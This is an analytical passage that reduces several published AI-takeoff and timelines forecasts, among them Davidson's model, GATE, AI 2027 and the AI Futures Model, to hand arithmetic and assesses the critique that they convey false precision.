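Simulations that step through time start from the same estimates. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of an economy that automates its work, uses an r of about 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated r for several fields. It sets λ at 0.4 and divides by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. The result therefore depends partly on an estimate chosen before the first time step, and running the simulation can't make that estimate more accurate.

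The estimate also has to be entered into the program correctly. The next calculation in the GATE paper, which sets the overall pace of software research, uses λ = 0.14 instead of 0.4. With β = 0.32, that would make r about 0.44. One of the two values of λ may come from an earlier draft, but they put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software growth starts out accelerating in 58% of runs, a share that depends only on the range of r. If new evidence moved the median r from 1.2 to 0.9 and kept the same ninefold spread, now running from 0.3 to 2.7, the share would fall to ln 2.7 / ln 9, or 45%. The evidence would affect a simulation's forecasts only after its designers made the same change to its inputs.

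## What remains when large simulations are simplified

The best-known takeoff forecasts come from programs with many parameters, which track hiring, chip supply and automation alongside the shared law. For several of these forecasts, a few lines of arithmetic nearly reproduce the headline figure and show which guesses lead to it and how much the rest of the program adds.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

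Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as the 20% level, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

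*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents Davidson's simulation of AI takeoff as three linked production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can therefore do, and how much this speeds up the economy and both kinds of research. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending on AI then starts to grow much faster.

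He reported the result in stages, and simple arithmetic reproduces three of the five.

| Stage | Davidson's result, years | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort only, at a constant average speed | 8 | 4 orders of magnitude / 0.5 a year = 8 |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks simulated | 12 | no short formula |
| With AI automating research and production | 5 | 12 / 2.5 = 4.8 |
| With inputs drawn at random, which narrows the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude | 4 | 5 × 3.3/4 = 4.1 |
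| With research possibly easier to automate than other work | 3 | no short formula |

The factor of 2.5 comes from an average. Suppose AI's share of tasks, f, rises steadily from 20% to 100% as the world crosses the gap, and people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − f). Each stretch of the gap then takes 1 − f times as long as it would without automation. That fraction falls from 0.8 to 0, averaging 0.4, so a crossing that would have taken 12 years takes 4.8. Davidson's simulations also made the crossing about 2.5 times faster, and he noted that they closely matched a toy model.

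The match is partly luck, because the average leaves out two opposing effects. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and AI would do its own tasks far more cheaply than people did. Under Davidson's assumptions about bottlenecks, the second effect could raise the speed-up to as much as 1/(1 − f)³, which would cut the 12 years to about 1.5. The simulation calculates how far the two effects offset each other.

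Crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude in five years implies that effective compute grows about sixfold a year. Crossing the narrower gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude in the median time of three years implies about 13-fold growth a year. Dividing the four-order gap by the final three years gives about 21-fold, but this combines numbers from different calculations.

An average rate also does not show how unevenly the speed increases. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, at different distances from full automation.

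| Years before full automation | Computing per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Software improves only slightly faster five years out than ten years out, but one year out it doubles every ten weeks. This path is the simulation's main contribution, although Davidson warns that simulated output grows too fast because the model has no delays in putting AI to use.

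Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. Its median date for full automation was 2043, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* already describes as feeling late. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same program gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because both compute and algorithms progressed faster than Davidson expected. He had deliberately made the conservative assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, while Tadepalli's central estimate implies about nine months. The earlier date required no change to the equations, and the hand calculation would have needed the same corrected input.

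### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Davidson set the growth of spending himself and calls those assumptions hacky. Epoch AI's GATE instead calculates spending by searching for the investment path that serves people best over time, allowing for the extra cost of building capacity quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, AI reaches full human ability in 2034 with GATE's median parameters.

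The four-sector formula avoids this choice by keeping chip purchases at a constant fraction of output. A one-off increase in that fraction changes only the date. For example, if effective compute is growing sixfold a year, spending ten times as much on it brings every milestone forward by ln 10/ln 6, or about 1.3 years.

When investors look ahead, no such shortcut gives the date. How much they should spend today depends on when automation will pay off, which depends on how much they spend today, so the program has to solve for the whole path at once. The result describes well-informed investment, but real companies may spend more or less.

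### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast when companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does their programming far faster and more cheaply than their engineers. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took.

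If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

D × (1 + q + q² + …) = D/(1 − q) months.

This is Solomonoff's series with a different fraction. With D = 4, the total is 40 months for q = 0.9 and 80 months for q = 0.95. For q = 1, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. The model used q = 0.9 and D = 4.5, so the horizon reached infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028. (A graph on the website had a caption giving 15% shorter doublings instead of 10%, which would bring the infinity forward to 30 months.)

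The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), pointing out that the curve would reach any threshold before the end of 2029 even if AI could currently manage only tasks a nanosecond long. The table shows how long it takes to reach six-week tasks (about 250 working hours), one forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder.

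| Starting horizon | Months with q = 0.9 | Months with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the model's value) | 29 | 45 |
| 15 seconds | 37 | 71 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 206 |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the milestone by only 15 months at q = 0.9, because almost all the extra doublings fit into the time just before the horizon becomes infinite. Although q largely determined the date, the original program used one fixed value for it, and the forecasters later added a range.

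The formula leaves out the program's assumption that AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, used a threshold of ten years of work. For that threshold, the formula gives about 37 months, or spring 2028. With median inputs, the program gave January 2027. The assumed speed-up therefore brought the date forward by more than a year.

That part of the program contained an error, which the AI Futures Project acknowledged in December 2025. The program assumed that a lasting doubling of research speed would produce a lasting doubling of the growth rate of software, however good the software became. In the shared law this means β = 0, so any positive λ produces an explosion. The forecasters wrote that they had not realised they were assuming this. Correcting this error and an interpolation method that overstated the speed-up from early AI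 systems moved the median date about two years later. Changes to other inputs added about three more years.

titotal also found that other curves fitted the data equally well. Two curves with three parameters each were almost indistinguishable on METR's measurements, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six plausible stories about the same data gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never.

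In a reply for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, Lifland acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. He at first wrote that the critique would not move his median much, then edited the reply to say it plausibly would.

### The AI Futures Model

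The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model, has 33 parameters and three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding, a milestone called Automated Coder. In the second, it catches up with the best people in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

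The model has its own explosion condition, for what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. In this scenario, a fully automated company's computing power and coding no longer improve, but better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. If b is the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one, the condition is b < 1.

In the shared law, each doubling of research speed takes b = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the condition b < 1 is equivalent to r > 1. The median b of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.79, and the b of about 0.7 in *AI 2027* to an r of about 2.1. The simulations gave a 38% chance that b is below 1 and a 17% chance that it is below 0.7. A normal distribution for ln b, with a median b of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.58, gives 38% and 18% without a step-by-step simulation.

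Simulating the model over time still matters for how fast AI improves when b is above 1, because computing power keeps growing in the full model. With Lifland's inputs, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years in 43% of runs, while research taste alone was enough for an explosion in 38%.

One parameter dominated the date of Automated Coder. It determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, as q does. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The effect is easy to reproduce. If Automated Coder is 16 doublings away and the first takes four months, it arrives after 2.7 years with q = 0.9, 5.3 years with q = 1 and 12 years with q = 1.1. The model's dates are spread more widely, probably because it also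 includes a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

In August 2026 the group added a way to avoid this problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) based most of their forecast on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They also gave a three-input formula that they said produces similar results to the full model. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

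Kokotajlo's median from the full model, which also used time horizons and company revenue, was about December 2027. The full model adds two main effects to the formula:

- Uplift accelerates as AI gets close to doing all coding tasks, so the doubling time shrinks.
- The growth of effective compute changes as AI speeds up research and as the supply of chips and staff changes.

Together with the other two methods, these effects move the date by about five months. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, the three forecasters gave final medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The spread between these medians is several times the difference between the formula and the program.

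### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A bigger change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

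Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast.

They responded by calculating a new date for the superhuman AI researcher milestone in several ways. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

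| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

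All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. The simple methods support that forecast almost as well as the full model does, since only one of them gives 2028.

The full model's date deserves the least weight. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate discards more than 96% of them under the August forecast that came closest, and the median of the rest depends on the extreme ends of ranges that the forecasters chose for other reasons. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues say they have not reached strong conclusions about why the model was wrong.

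METR's estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be between 1.08 and 2.5. The public report also omits the evidence behind METR's view that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa built his model in about 15 hours to see how much of the AI Futures Model's forecast would survive simplification. He kept the shared law and dropped time horizons and research taste. People do only the tasks that AI can't yet do, and no task can replace another. If L is the number of human researchers, C computing power and f the automated share of tasks, then

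growth rate of S = k × (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E)^v

The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure the returns to labour and compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. When v is higher, effective compute doesn't have to grow as much to automate a given share of the remaining tasks.

The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and the equation for f is enough to get close to that date. With f starting at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, f/(1 − f) has to rise 165-fold. At the middle value of 1/v, 2.85, this takes a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace f would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa also assumes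 that staff and compute grow more slowly after 2029, and stepping the equations forward with that slowdown gives early 2033.

In his constant-speed calculation, Davidson assumed that effective compute grows only about threefold a year, so closing his gap of four orders of magnitude takes 8 years. At 13-fold a year, it would take 3.6 years, before counting any speed-up from automation.

Software nevertheless grows less than exponentially in Kwa's model, and the reason is an inequality. Late in the run, the share of tasks left to people, 1 − f, shrinks in proportion to S^(−v). Each remaining task therefore gets S^v times as many people, which multiplies the speed of research by S^(αv). Rising difficulty divides it by S^β. With staff and compute held constant, the growth rate changes in proportion to

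S^(αv − β).

Growth accelerates only if αv exceeds β. This condition is the same as the capability half of Tadepalli's two-part condition when tasks can't replace one another at all. Kwa's highest α is 0.35 and his highest v is 1/1.5, so αv never exceeds about 0.23, while β is always at least 0.3. Automation helps even less earlier in the run, because the exponent is f × α × v. No draw from his ranges can therefore produce a software explosion, so the lack of one in his graphs is not evidence against a software explosion.

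Software still improves enormously, because progress starts fast and the inputs keep growing. The next table shows the model stepped forward from the middle of each range.

| Start of year | Software growth in that year's pace | Total gain since 2026 | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5-fold a year | 1 | 38% |
| 2029 | 4.3-fold | about 80 | 88% |
| 2032 | 2.7-fold | about 2,600 | 98% |
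| 2035 | 2.5-fold | about 40,000 | 99.6% |

Kwa's own runs mostly give a gain of between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035, though elsewhere in the note he puts the top at 100 million-fold. A 1,000-fold gain requires only slightly more than one doubling a year for nine years.

Kwa says his simplified model forecasts when AI research becomes almost fully automated, not what happens afterwards. In his equations, AI approaches 100% automation without reaching it. If it did reach 100%, AI labour would grow in proportion to S and the condition would become α > β, which is barely possible within his ranges. If better software also let the same chips run proportionally more experiments, the condition would be α + ζ > β, which holds over most of his range. Whether growth explodes after full automation therefore depends on how software affects experiments, and the model's date for 99% automation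 gives almost no information about that.

The small model fits the November evidence no better than the large one does. In Kwa's equations, AI multiplies the speed of software research by (1/(1 − f))^α. With mid-range parameter values, this multiplier is about 1.2 by November 2026. It reaches 1.7 only if α, v and the starting share of automated tasks are all near the top of their ranges. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores are not the same as S, but the small model's inputs were probably too cautious, and having fewer parameters did not make up for that.

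### The charge of false precision

titotal's broader complaint was about "people treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research". The argument behind it has four premises. Most inputs are guesses, a few of those guesses determine the result, the data can't choose between rival models, and readers mistake detail for evidence. If all four hold, a simulation's dates look far more reliable than they are.

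The modellers accept that most of their inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses", and Kwa calls his own inputs educated guesses. The three-input formula for coding uplift also needs guesses, so giving a single month from it would be as falsely precise as giving one from a simulation. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for current uplift gives May 2028, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gives autumn 2027, and 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, gives spring 2030.

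Some results do depend on very few guesses. In the clearest case, changing one parameter moves the date between 2028 and 2049, so the other 32 could not make it reliable. Kwa found this by examining the model, however, and the forecasters then moved most of their weight to a measure less sensitive to the shape of the curve. In Kwa's own model, the date depends mainly on β and v, and the other parameters have modest effects. Extra parameters may therefore do little harm to a date, but they also add little to its accuracy.

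titotal's two curves show that the time-horizon data available in 2025 could not determine the shape of future growth. METR had 11 data points, too few to support a model with six or more free parameters. titotal favoured METR's choice of a plain exponential when it came to fitting so few points. A plain exponential is also a forecast, though, and one that allows for no feedback from AI to research. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic counts against it, although nobody could have established that from the 11 points.

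Evidence that readers mistake detail for precision is mostly indirect. titotal reports seeing people base life decisions on *AI 2027*, and found that a widely shared graph, presented as the scenario's prediction, did not come from any version of the model. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. The description of the original model's other forecasting method included a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the program never used the fit, and the forecasters entered the date themselves. In both cases, readers saw a link between data and forecast that was not in the calculation.

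The modellers have since become more explicit about how far they trust their programs. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not trust the model very much for timelines, and trusted it even less for takeoff speeds. Such caveats, like Tadepalli's about his 49%, help only if people repeat them with the number, and people can easily share a dated graph without them.

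Publishing a model exposes its assumptions only to readers who can reduce it to something short enough to check. Simulation is often defended on the grounds that it forces people to state their assumptions, and the published code of *AI 2027* did let titotal find problems that a purely intuitive forecast would have hidden. But the code also assumed that β = 0, and its developers did not notice for months. Anyone who wrote the research equation in the form of the shared law would have had to choose a value for β, and zero would have stood out.

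Simulations can also reveal that a set of beliefs is inconsistent. titotal ran the *AI 2027* equations backwards and found that they implied AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Each assumption looked reasonable on its own, and the conflict appeared only when the program connected them. This is a stronger defence of simulations than the appeal to transparency, because the conflict could not have been found from any single inequality.

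A simulation also gives milestones that people can check before the outcome is known. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress was thus behind the scenario on most of the measures but ahead on the one that drives the feedback loop. An average over many milestones can be close to the prediction even if the simulated mechanism is wrong.

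The most informative test was the speed-up that had a probability below 4% in the August forecast. It counted against the model because the forecasters had published a full range of speeds for a particular month. A condition such as r > 1 cannot by itself be used to predict anything about November 2026. Kwa notes that testing these models on earlier years is probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.
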